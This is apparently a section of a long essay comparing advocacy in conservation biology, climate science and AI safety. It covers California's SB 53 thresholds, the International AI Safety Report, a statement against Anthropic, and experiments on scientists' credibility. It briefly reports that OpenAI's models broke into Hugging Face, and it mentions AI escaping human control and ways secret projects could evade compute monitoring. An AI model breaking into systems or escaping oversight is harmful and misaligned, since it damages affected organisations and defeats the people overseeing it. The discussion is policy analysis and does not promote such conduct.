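SB 53 includes a process for updating its definitions as they become outdated. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the review criteria listed in the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, developers should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, and outsiders should be able to check. The first criterion favors defining coverage by computation rather than by safety tests, which a lab can complete only once a model exists. The second has proved harder to meet. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about three times the computation specified in the legal threshold, but after Kaplan's article he thought that several of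 them had fallen below it.

The department can only make recommendations, and the legislature has to pass any change. *SB 1047*, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition each year by regulation. That would have been quicker, but it would also have given the companies a smaller group to lobby. The European Union's AI Act is more flexible still. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can adjust this threshold without a new law and can impose the same duties on a model below it.

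Every additional law makes coordination harder. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a change by one legislature does not bind the other two. International plans can also depend on an assumption about how much computation a dangerous model needs. The LessWrong post discusses Plan A, a proposal to make advances in algorithms public and monitor every cluster of chips large enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs far fewer chips than the planners thought, a secret project could use the published methods on an unmonitored cluster.

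Political support for revising a policy tends to come after something has gone wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. In November, the Governor of California announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

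Better information could make revision less dependent on accidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in poor rules by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. It presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, since companies must disclose how they manage risks and later laws can build on those disclosures. But the law's reports on individual models cover only those trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the state cannot use them to judge whether it set the line too high. Some of the most capable models fall below the line, and the public learned this because Kaplan chose to write about them. Duck biologists would not judge a hunting limit by counting birds only where hunting is allowed. California could require large developers to report the training computation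 and safety test results of any model that performs as well as one already above the line, even if the law's other duties did not apply to it.

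## Where fields placed their advocacy

Advocacy means publicly supporting a particular policy or decision. A researcher who finds that a legal threshold misses some of the most capable AI models is advocating if they ask the legislature for a different threshold, but not if they only publish the finding. People join a crisis discipline because they want to prevent some harm, so they usually want somebody to advocate. They disagree about whether their scientific society or a separate organization should do it, and whether the people who assess the evidence should take part.

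### The ecologists who founded The Nature Conservancy

American ecologists were arguing about advocacy seventy years before conservation biologists had a society. According to Brussard and Tull, in *Conservation Biology and Four Types of Advocacy*, members of the Ecological Society of America were already divided when they formed it in 1915 over whether it should work to preserve natural areas.

Victor Shelford, the first president of the Ecological Society of America, led a committee that listed natural areas worth saving and pressed for their protection. Many of his colleagues thought a scientific society should not lobby, and in the mid-1940s the society stopped the committee from doing so. Shelford and his allies set up the Ecologists' Union in 1946. They renamed it The Nature Conservancy in 1950 and incorporated it as a non-profit in 1951.

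After the split, the Ecological Society could run its journals and meetings without asking its members to agree on which forests to save. The Conservancy could raise money from people who had never read an ecology paper. It could also protect land by buying it, without having to persuade a legislature. Its first purchase, in 1955, was 60 acres of the Mianus River Gorge in New York State. Becoming a major landowner would probably have displaced scholarship as a learned society's main work.

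This arrangement required the ecologists to give up control. In 1999 the Conservancy had a gas well drilled on a Texas reserve that sheltered one of the last wild populations of Attwater's prairie chicken. Members of the Ecological Society could complain but had no vote. The Conservancy also came to influence the field's ideas. Peter Kareiva was its chief scientist when he proposed the revised principles for conservation that Soulé disliked. A separate organization with a large budget and its own scientists can move a field in a direction that the field's societies did not choose.

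The split did not settle the question of advocacy for the Ecological Society either. In 1991 the society published the Sustainable Biosphere Initiative, a research agenda meant to help with environmental decisions. By then, the scientists who most wanted a mission-driven society had founded a new one.

### A policy office inside the society

The Society for Conservation Biology tried to do both jobs itself. For more than a decade, its governors discussed hiring an executive director or opening a policy office in Washington. In June 2000 they voted for an executive office, which opened in October 2001 in Arlington, Virginia, across the river from the capital. The society dates its policy program to January 2007, when it hired John Fitzgerald as its first policy director.

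The program's goal was to inform policy with conservation science. The governors and a policy committee chose five issues: climate change, scientific integrity in government decisions, international agreements on biodiversity, biological security, and investment and procurement. Some of these are much closer to a biologist's expertise than others. A population geneticist, for example, knows a good deal about what a biodiversity treaty should protect but probably not much about government procurement.

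An office like this can speak up when it is too risky for individual members to do so, because a society with thousands of members is harder to punish. Brussard and Tull describe the case of the Fish Passage Center, whose staff counted fish at dams on the Snake and Columbia rivers. A federal judge relied on the center's data and recommendations when ordering dam operators to release more water for the fish. Senator Larry Craig of Idaho then had the center's funding cut off, and it stayed open only because an appeals court stepped in. Brussard and Tull call this kind of situation a tragic choice, in which a government biologist can either publish and lose a job or keep quiet and let the damage happen.

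Brussard had been the society's first secretary-treasurer, and the article appeared in its journal a month after the policy program began. The article also gives a good example of a scientist advocating without passing off opinions as findings. In 1998 biologists knew of only two places where a butterfly called the Carson wandering skipper had lived. One had become a shopping mall, and the other was in the path of a planned freeway bypass in Nevada. The US Fish and Wildlife Service would not let the state's transportation department proceed until the department had dealt with the threat to the butterfly.

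Brussard and Tull monitored the bypass site for two years and found that the butterfly had already disappeared from it, because of earlier development and a badly executed wetland project. They also searched many square miles of the grass its caterpillars eat, and found two other populations about 50 and 70 miles away. When they negotiated with the transportation department on the wildlife agency's behalf, they sorted what they had to say into three groups:

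- what they knew, which was that two populations survived and the one at the bypass site was gone
- what they thought they knew, which was that the old site was probably beyond recovery and the remaining populations would very likely die out without active management
- their opinion, which was that federal highway money should help save the butterfly even though the new road had not harmed it

They got $200,000 for conservation, and they think they succeeded because they kept these three things apart. That may be partly true, but the wildlife agency could also delay the road, which gave a department that wanted to start building a good reason to pay. The method is still worth copying because it let the engineers reject the opinion without disputing the data.

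### The dismissal of Erica Fleishman

Conservation biologists disagreed about how to apply this distinction in their own journal. Erica Fleishman, the editor of *Conservation Biology*, had been removing statements of advocacy from research papers. In 2012 the society let her go, and several members of the editorial board quit.

Suppose a paper reports that a road has halved a turtle population, and ends by recommending that the state close the road. The argument for deleting the recommendation is that the turtle counts don't support it by themselves. Closing the road would affect the people who drive on it, and a turtle biologist has no special knowledge of how to weigh their interests against the turtles'. The biologist can give an opinion in an essay or editorial, where readers are less likely to mistake it for a result.

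The argument for keeping the sentence is that conservation biology has always been openly mission-driven. Soulé printed the field's values next to its factual claims in 1985, so every reader of the journal already knows that an author may be assuming that losing the turtles would be bad. Without the recommendation, a busy official also has to work out what follows from the counts and may get it wrong.

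An editor could often have found wording that met both concerns. "The population will not recover while the road stays open" is a prediction that turtle biologists are qualified to make. Officials who want the turtles to recover will see that the road has to close, and those who care more about the drivers can still use the prediction.

The harder problem was that the governors who oversaw the policy program also employed the editor. They therefore had a say in what the society campaigned for and in who decided how much campaigning its research papers could contain. Even if they had dismissed Fleishman for good reasons unrelated to politics, outsiders would have had trouble believing it. The Ecological Society and the Conservancy could not have had this dispute, because neither could fire the other's staff.

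### How the climate panel approves a report

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, through two United Nations agencies, to assess research on climate change. It does no research of its own. Its reports are supposed to be relevant to policy but not to recommend policies.

The process is slow and elaborate. Government delegates first agree on an outline. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses among them. The unpaid authors assess published research. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments comment on the second, and the authors have to respond to every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 papers and received about 78,000 comments. Delegates then meet to approve the summary for policymakers line by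 line, with authors there to check that the wording still matches the underlying chapters. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole without editing them.

Scientists writing for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) avoid recommending policies mostly by using conditional sentences. *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, an IPCC report from 2018, found that limiting warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius, with little or no overshoot, would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030. Governments had already named 1.5 degrees as a goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement, so the scientists could describe what meeting it would require without telling any government to make the cut. Campaigners then quoted the figure in their own demands.

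Because governments approve the summaries line by line, the summaries are unusually hard to dismiss. A diplomat whose government has approved a sentence can't easily call it alarmism at climate talks. But the procedure also gives every government a chance to remove what it dislikes. In Berlin in 2014, delegates cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary on reducing emissions, because some governments feared that others would use them in negotiations. The material stayed in the longer report, which far fewer officials read. The process is also slow, and a full set of assessments comes out only every five to seven years.

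### The International AI Safety Report

AI has had something similar since 2024, the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned at the summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The organizers modeled it partly on the climate panel's assessments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. As Dobbe recounts, 96 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the European Union and the United Nations. The advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers have the final say. The report summarizes existing research and recommends no policies.

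The biggest difference from the climate panel is that governments do not approve the AI report's text, which makes it much quicker to produce. An interim version came out in May 2024, about six months after the summit, and the second full edition followed in February 2026, with two short updates in between. It also means that no delegation can demand that the writers delete a chart, but that ministers can ignore an awkward finding without contradicting anything they agreed to.

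The AI report also has no equivalent of the 1.5-degree goal. Governments have not agreed on how much risk of losing control over AI is acceptable, and nobody can calculate how much a particular safeguard reduces that risk. As a result, the report can state that a safeguard often fails, but not how many safeguards a government needs.

Dobbe, who works on the safety of software-based systems at Delft University of Technology, published a response to the 2025 edition within about a week. Dobbe's main complaint is that the edition treats safety too much as a technical problem. Dobbe thinks this is because software engineers and computer scientists dominate AI development and use the tools they know. The edition mentions system safety, an older engineering discipline that also examines management, operators and the law, but omits it from the executive summary. Dobbe also objects that the edition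 does not explain who chose the list of risks, how, or whether the list is complete.

The complaint about technical framing fits the chapters on remedies better than the chapters on risks. The risks in the 2025 edition included lost jobs, market concentration, environmental damage and threats to privacy, none of which is purely technical, but the remedies were mostly technical. The rule against recommending policy may have encouraged this, since describing how well a filter blocks dangerous answers sounds more neutral than describing how well a liability law works. But the climate panel assesses carbon taxes and emissions trading without endorsing either, and the AI report's writers could assess audits or liability in the same way without breaking the rule. The climate panel also has a better answer to Dobbe's question about who chose the topics, because governments agree on its outlines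 and the panel then publishes them.

Dobbe has an interest in the outcome, having recommended more attention to their own discipline. The objection is still useful to anyone designing such a panel, because experts who never recommend a policy influence policy when they decide which risks and remedies to cover.

### Organizations that both research and campaign

By 2026, AI safety had versions of all these arrangements. No source makes this comparison, so the table is only a rough guide. Some organizations have also changed their work over time.

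| Arrangement | Earlier example | AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate organization for action | The Nature Conservancy | PauseAI, ControlAI |
| Research and advocacy together | Society for Conservation Biology | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, MIRI |
| Assessment without recommendations | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report |

PauseAI and ControlAI campaign for limits on AI development. MIRI, which began as a research institute, now mainly tries to warn policymakers and the public. The Center for AI Safety runs a computing cluster for researchers and describes its projects as research, field-building and advocacy. METR is closest to the last row of the table, but it produces new evidence instead of summarizing other people's.

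Members of the Society for Conservation Biology elect its governors and vote on its plans, so it can reasonably claim to speak for them when it takes a position. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, both in the middle row, answer to boards and donors instead. AI safety's closest equivalent to a general society is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which holds an annual conference and used the first one, in February 2025, to call on governments to act. But it is young, and few of the field's public arguments are made through it.

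Nobody has clear authority to say what AI safety researchers believe as a group. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told *Fortune* that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company had counted that community among its closest allies for most of its history. Adler may well be right, but it would be hard to name any organization that is the community's voice.

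Keeping research and campaigning in separate organizations does little good if outsiders don't notice the separation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of social media posts claiming that former employees, organizations and public figures who warn about AI were part of a paid influence campaign. Johnston argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted the accusations, but concedes that many well-funded groups do try to spread their message about AI risk. Johnston is not a neutral observer, since he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group involved in the dispute. If this account is accurate, though, the accusers did not much care whether their targets published research or organized protests.

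### The statement against Anthropic

The clearest case of a research organization campaigning is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself even as the company warns that such AI could escape human control. It also says that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power.

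Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the center led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. In its earlier press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center announced that it had "joined" a coalition. Anyone who read only the release could have thought the center was one of many signatories without realizing it had organized the effort.

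The signatories agree on little else. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they include safety researchers, AI ethicists, advocates of open-source AI and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. This breadth is evidence that the criticism isn't confined to one faction. But some signatories want AI development to slow down and others want it to speed up, so they can't all want the same thing done about Anthropic. The statement therefore names no law or regulation.

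Brussard and Tull's advice to separate data, conjecture and opinion is helpful here, though they did not have open letters in mind. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Whether it did so "quietly" is more doubtful, because CNN covered the change that month. The company has also lobbied on AI bills, but "self-serving" is a claim about its motives rather than a fact. The charge that Anthropic is building what it warns against has good support. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that self-improving AI should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". Anthropic then disclosed in a filing for investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The statement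 combines all of this in three sentences, so a reader who accepts the facts may feel obliged to accept the opinion too.

In late November, an Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a general defense of the company that, as quoted, did not mention the statement. The spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Other leading labs did publish safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, which is some evidence for this. But the argument depends on Anthropic setting a good example, and the spokesperson did not address critics' complaint that the example has got worse.

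The Future of Life Institute both assesses AI companies and campaigns against them, which can be awkward. In July its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compared nine AI companies' safety practices. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, Anthropic came first with a C+ and led in five of the six categories. In November the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improving AI.

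These judgments can both be right. The company with the best grade may still fall short, and none of the index's six categories is specifically about how fast a company is pursuing self-improving AI. But anyone who saw only the grade would have formed a very different view of Anthropic from anyone who saw only the November announcement. The announcement also quotes a sentence from the statement about curbing Anthropic's political influence, but that sentence does not appear in the published version. The organizers may have changed the text late, but an assessor would normally check a quotation before publishing it.

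The index also depends partly on information that companies provide. Mistral, a French company that came last, has already objected to it, telling Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalizes developers who let customers download and adapt their models. A company that expects the institute to campaign against it in November has less reason to fill in its questionnaire in July. The problem is worse for METR, which needs the labs' permission to test unreleased models. None of the signatories listed on the statement's website gives METR as an affiliation, though that could be chance.

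Individual researchers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by signing in their own names. Geoffrey Irving signed, as did Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a senior editor of the Alignment Journal. Their signatures commit neither the journal nor Irving's organization, Resolution. But Anthropic researchers who submit a paper arguing that one of the company's safety methods works might reasonably prefer an editor who has not signed a statement calling their employer unsafe, just as a critic of Google DeepMind might prefer an editor who does not work there. The journal has eight senior editors, so it can give either paper to someone else. It would help to write down a rule for reassigning such papers before the first one arrives, since conservation biologists argued about advocacy only after their editor had started deleting sentences.

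## Whether advocacy damages credibility or distorts research

Some scientists who dislike advocacy fear that the public will stop trusting researchers who campaign, while others fear that these researchers will do worse research. A biologist who marches against a road may lose the trust of local drivers and still count turtles accurately. Another may never speak in public but, wanting to protect the turtles, leave out surveys that found many of them. Better public relations might help the first biologist but would not correct the second one's data. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, similarly distinguishes losing credibility with the public from losing it with colleagues, who may doubt that a campaigner can still be objective.

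### Lackey's warning and the citizenship argument

In 2007 the fisheries scientist Robert Lackey warned about policy preferences hidden in scientific language. For example, a biologist can measure the fall in salmon numbers after a river is dammed, but calling the river "degraded", which sounds equally factual, implies that it ought to be as it was before the dam. A farmer who relies on the reservoir may disagree. Lackey feared that such preferences would harm both the quality of science and its reputation. Once they take root, he wrote, it is unclear "how scientific independence and credibility can survive over the long term".

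Nelson and Vucetich (2009), in *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and rewrote them as lists of premises. They rejected nearly all of them, including a common argument in favor of advocacy, that science is full of value judgments and scientists therefore cannot avoid advocating. Choosing a research topic involves values, they replied, but it isn't the same as promoting a policy. The argument they accepted is that scientists are citizens first. It has six premises, some factual and some moral:

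| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| Scientists owe society some service as scientists | Moral |
| Advocacy conflicts in some way with science | Factual |
| Advocacy is valuable and intellectually demanding | Both |
| Scientists have a duty to be good citizens | Moral |
| Good citizens have a duty to advocate as well as they can | Moral |
| The conflict with science seldom outweighs that duty | Both |

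Opponents of advocacy can accept the first three premises. They disagree with Nelson and Vucetich mainly about the last one, because they think advocacy's damage to science usually outweighs its benefits. This dispute is partly factual, so experiments can help settle it.

The fifth premise is weaker than Nelson and Vucetich suggest. They call it uncontroversial, but many people think a good citizen may vote, pay taxes and otherwise keep quiet. They also define advocacy broadly enough to include assessing a policy as well as promoting one. By that definition, the climate panel advocates whenever it reports how well a carbon tax works, and many scientists already fulfil their duty to advocate without endorsing any policy. The argument therefore gives less support to campaigning for a particular law than to assessing policies.

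They responded to the fear of lost credibility partly by defining scientific credibility as something only other scientists can grant or withdraw. Only other scientists, they argued, can judge questions such as whether a sample was large enough. They named E. O. Wilson, Stuart Pimm and Jane Lubchenco as advocates whose colleagues still respected them. These examples show that advocacy doesn't always ruin a reputation, but all three were eminent, and a young researcher's reputation might suffer more. The definition also leaves out the voters and officials who decide whether to act on a scientist's advice.

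Nelson and Vucetich defended only advocacy that is both justified and transparent. Advocacy is justified when the advocate sets out the whole argument, including its value premises, and transparent when the advocate uses only arguments they believe are sound, even if other arguments would persuade more people. The biologist who wrote "degraded" would not meet the first condition. So Nelson and Vucetich mostly agree with Lackey about hidden preferences, but not about whether a scientist who has stated a preference openly should go on to promote it.

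### Experiments on mild and controversial advocacy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested how Americans react to a scientist who advocates. The study had 1,235 participants, according to Krisch's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Each read a short biography of an invented scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. According to IFLScience, some participants were told that he was a climate scientist and others that he was chief meteorologist at a local television station.

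The publisher's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) describes six versions of the post. Wilson announced a recent finding, discussed the risks of climate change, set out the pros and cons of several policies, called for action in general, called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal-burning power plants, or called for more nuclear plants. Only the nuclear version harmed his credibility, and Eos described the loss as slight. The credibility of scientists in general did not noticeably fall.

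"Five out of six" sounds more reassuring than it should, because the posts that announced a finding or listed pros and cons weren't advocacy. Wilson endorsed a specific policy in only two posts, and one of those damaged his credibility somewhat. In The Conversation, one of Kotcher's co-authors added that participants had rated all the posts as more scientific than political, and that conservatives found Wilson less credible whatever he wrote. Each participant saw only one post, without the interview it advertised.

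The same research center then tested whether the damage to credibility came from the policy being advocated rather than from advocacy itself. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 Americans a newspaper article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Wilson gave only information, proposed a law to inform the public, or proposed a law that would require something of people. For flu, the mild proposal was signs about handwashing and the controversial one was compulsory yearly flu shots.

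Recommending compulsory shots lowered Wilson's rating by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. But the controversial proposal on severe weather raised his rating by 0.26 points, and the one on climate change made no difference. The mild proposals on severe weather and climate change each raised it by almost 0.3 points. The questionnaire mistakenly showed eight buttons above a scale numbered from one to seven. This may have made the answers less precise, but it affected all the groups alike. The experiment supports the view that people react to what a scientist recommends as well as to the fact that he recommends something.

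*The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dutch experiment on an even less contentious subject, in which 996 people read a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. In the neutral version, an invented professor explained the effects on the climate. In the other, he also urged readers to remove their tiles, suggested financial help for those who did, and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers found the advocate slightly more credible, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation overall, and average scores were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7 in every version.

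Most of the gain was in how sensitive and public-spirited the professor seemed. It may have come from his practicing what he preached rather than from the advocacy itself, since the advocating text was also longer and more personal. That text did not make readers feel more called to do something about their gardens. People who worried less about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible than the neutral professor, so advocacy divided readers a little even on a topic as minor as garden tiles. The scores also started high, which left them little room to rise.

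### Protests and political endorsements

Protest is a harder test of whether advocacy damages credibility. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) analyzed answers from 2,856 Americans who had read a news article about a protest against offshore drilling. In some versions of the article the protesters marched legally, and in others they broke the law and were arrested. Some versions also said that an environmental scientist named Alex Fraser had endorsed or joined the protest, while the rest did not mention Fraser.

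Fraser's involvement did not reduce trust in environmental scientists as a group. The answers were about 38 times more likely if involvement had no effect on that trust than if it had one. For trust in Fraser personally, the ratio was only 1.85, which is hardly evidence either way. That analysis also compared only participants who read that Fraser endorsed the protest with those who read that Fraser joined it, because the others read about no scientist and had nobody to rate. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people would have trusted Fraser more if Fraser had stayed out of the protest. Many participants may barely have noticed Fraser, since only 29 percent of those who read about the scientist's part mentioned it when describing the article.

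In the first study in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026), 491 Americans read about one scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who gave talks and interviews. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They agreed about equally with both scientists.

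In the second study, 636 people compared a scientist arrested for blocking trains with one who taught classes and organized lectures. On a ten-point scale, they rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.7 on average and the teacher's at 8.2. This gap of about half a standard deviation was much wider than in the first study. They also trusted the activist's whole field less, by a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were greatest among people who already had little trust in science.

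These figures may overstate how much activism damages credibility, because each participant rated both scientists and was therefore encouraged to compare them, which newspaper readers seldom do. The descriptions in the first study also differed in more than activism. The activist said there was no strong divide between the research and the campaigning, while the other scientist claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Some participants may not have objected to rallies but reasonably wondered whether the activist's opinions had influenced the research.

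The largest loss of trust followed a real partisan endorsement. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The next summer, Zhang told half of a sample of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023). Among Trump supporters, the news lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in American scientists generally by about 0.15. Only 23 percent of Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement asked to read *Nature*'s articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, compared with 37 percent of those told about the design. Biden supporters' opinions changed little, and Zhang found little sign that the endorsement had improved anyone's view of Biden.

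By endorsing a candidate, *Nature* lost readers who might have benefited from its medical information and gained almost nothing in return. A learned society or research institute could probably suffer similar harm if it did the same, though readers in 2021 were unusually divided over both Trump and vaccines. Backing a particular safety rule seems much less risky, as long as voters don't associate the rule with one party.

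All these studies measured how people reacted within minutes of reading a short text, and most of the texts were about fictional people. A real scientist's reputation develops over years, as opponents respond and journalists choose what to quote. The experiments can rule out an automatic collapse in trust whenever a scientist supports a policy, but they did not test the effect of ten years of campaigning.

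### What it costs to admit one's values

Nelson and Vucetich wanted advocates to state their values openly, but doing so also has a drawback. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2015 experiment with 494 Americans recruited online. It concerned BPA, a chemical used in plastics. A fictional scientist concluded either that BPA was harmful or that it wasn't, and in some versions he also said he prioritized public health or economic growth.

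On a seven-point scale, participants rated the scientist 0.31 points lower if he said he put public health first, and 0.75 points lower if he said he put growth first, than if he said nothing about values. Participants who shared his values also rated him lower, but mainly when his conclusion fit those values. Among participants who put public health first, the scientist's statement that he did too lowered his rating by 0.63 points when he concluded that BPA was harmful, but had almost no effect when he concluded that it was safe. Among participants who favored growth, his statement that he did too lowered his rating by 0.82 points when he found BPA safe, but had no effect when he found it harmful.

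The groups behind these last figures were small, and the sample was younger and more liberal than the country as a whole. But the pattern makes sense. A conclusion that goes against a scientist's wishes is less likely to be wishful thinking, so readers have reason to take it more seriously. For the same reason, a drop in ratings isn't always a harm. People who trust a scientist less after learning about a commitment that could have affected the research may just be better informed.

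Nelson and Vucetich would tell the scientist to speak openly anyway, because scientists have a duty to be trustworthy even though they don't fully control whether others trust them. This advice is ethically sound, but it puts honest scientists at a disadvantage to those who hide their preferences. A journal could reduce this by asking every author for the same kind of statement about their preferences.

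### How a cause can bend research

None of the experiments examined whether advocates do worse research, because the scientists in them were invented and had no data. *The conundrum of agenda-driven science in conservation* (Peery, Jones and colleagues, 2019) addresses that danger. The nine authors, who include Daniel Simberloff, the critic of Diamond's rule about large reserves, consider advocacy by scientists essential to conservation. But they object to what they call agenda-driven science, in which researchers deliberately break professional norms to bring about an outcome they want. Researchers can do this while producing results or while publicizing them. The authors think polarized disputes make it more tempting, because each side wants to win.

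Under this definition, a biologist can lobby for a law all year without doing anything wrong, provided the report includes every survey. Hiding an awkward survey is wrong even for a biologist who has never joined a campaign. This is a better test than counting a scientist's public statements because it is based on the research itself.

The definition covers only deliberate acts, and much bias is probably not deliberate. Suppose a biologist surveys ten ponds and finds fewer frogs than before at six of them. The other four surveys took place in heavy rain, so the biologist leaves them out as unreliable. That may be the right decision, but the rain might have seemed less important if those four ponds had also shown a decline. The biologist has not lied or broken any obvious rule, and would probably not consider this misconduct. A better protection is to write down before the first survey how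 much rain disqualifies a count.

Dablander and colleagues evidently sympathize with climate protest, since their study of it ends by calling for pressure from below to force governments to act. They had predicted that a scientist's involvement would turn readers against offshore drilling and toward the activists, but they reported that it did neither. They had submitted the study as a registered report, which means the journal reviewed their plan before they collected data and agreed to publish whatever they found. This format removes much of the temptation to bury a disappointing result.

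The registered plan limited what the researchers could do with their data, but it did less to restrain their interpretation. Their abstract suggests that scientists can protest "without compromising their credibility", though they never compared Fraser with a scientist who stayed away from the protest. The paper describes the design in full, so readers can spot this gap, as Thürmer and colleagues did. Even when a study is registered, critics still have to check how the researchers interpret the data.

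Nelson and Vucetich's account of impartiality suggests another safeguard. They wrote that a judge should care about justice and should change a ruling when someone shows that it rests on a mistake. An advocate could likewise state in advance what finding would lead them to withdraw a recommendation. For example, a researcher who wants AI companies to adopt a monitoring method might say how many missed attacks in an independent test would be too many. Everyone could then see if the researcher explained away bad results.

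Shared beliefs can also distort a whole field without distorting any single paper. In *Notes from the other existential risk* (2026), a climate practitioner recalls that campaigners long treated adaptation (preparing for the effects of a warmer climate) as surrender. People who wanted to cut emissions worried that discussing adaptation would weaken the case for cuts. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". He had changed his mind by 2008, but adaptation arrived late in many of the places that needed it most and is still short of money.

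The essay suggests that AI safety may be making the same mistake by concentrating on how companies build AI and neglecting how society could cope with it. It quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, who argue that controlling development gets harder as the number of developers grows. The essay is one person's recollection and concerns campaigning more than research. But a field where a few donors decide what to fund could plausibly neglect important topics in this way, and reviewing individual papers would not reveal the gap because the missing papers were never written.

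### Advice from people with a stake in AI

None of the experiments featured an AI researcher, and the public doesn't trust all kinds of scientist equally. Most of the fictional advocates also seemed independent, whereas many of the best-informed people in AI safety work for frontier labs or depend on donors who want particular policies. Beall and colleagues cite earlier research that found people trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones. Elliott and colleagues cite evidence that trust falls when researchers disclose industry funding. A lab employee therefore probably starts with less trust than Dr. Wilson had, before advocating anything.

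People also tend to believe speakers more when they argue against their own interests. If an engineer at a lab reports that the company's main safety method fails, outsiders have good reason to listen, because the finding could delay a product and damage the engineer's career. Outsiders should want an independent test if the engineer reports that the method works. A researcher at an organization that donors fund to prevent catastrophe might go against their own interests by reporting that a feared behavior is rare, and outsiders should give that finding extra weight too.

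Sometimes nobody can tell whether a warning helps or hurts the interests of the person giving it. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could be catastrophic, the warning may invite regulation that costs the company money. It may also advertise how powerful the company's models are, or help to pass rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The warning could be sincere in either case. Outsiders therefore can't just discount claims that benefit the speaker, and have to judge the evidence behind the warning.

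Employment also makes Nelson and Vucetich's standard of transparency harder to meet. They ask advocates to use the arguments they actually believe, but a lab's communications staff may decide which arguments an employee can publish. The employee can then honestly defend every published sentence and still mislead readers, because the company removed other arguments. The employee could at least state that the company reviewed the text.

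Nelson and Vucetich accept that the risk of losing a main source of research money can justify staying out of a particular campaign, but not giving up advocacy altogether. They wrote mainly about ecologists, who have many possible issues to choose from. If one donor funds much of a field and cares about most of its policy questions, the same exception could justify silence on nearly every important issue.

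The climate practitioner also says that campaigners presented 1.5 degrees of warming as a cliff edge, though the science described many thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 degrees, campaigners had to explain why the situation was not hopeless. AI safety advocates take a similar risk when they name a year for the arrival of human-level AI, because a missed date is easy to remember and ridicule. They could instead recommend precautions that would be useful whether human-level AI arrives early or late.

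The essay also warns against treating China as a permanent enemy, since the country once obstructed climate agreements but now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels. It questions whether a disaster will produce regulation by itself. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the practitioner expected attention to fade unless a broad movement kept up the pressure. Attention has not quite faded in California, where the break-in led to calls for a stronger law, but no such law has passed yet.

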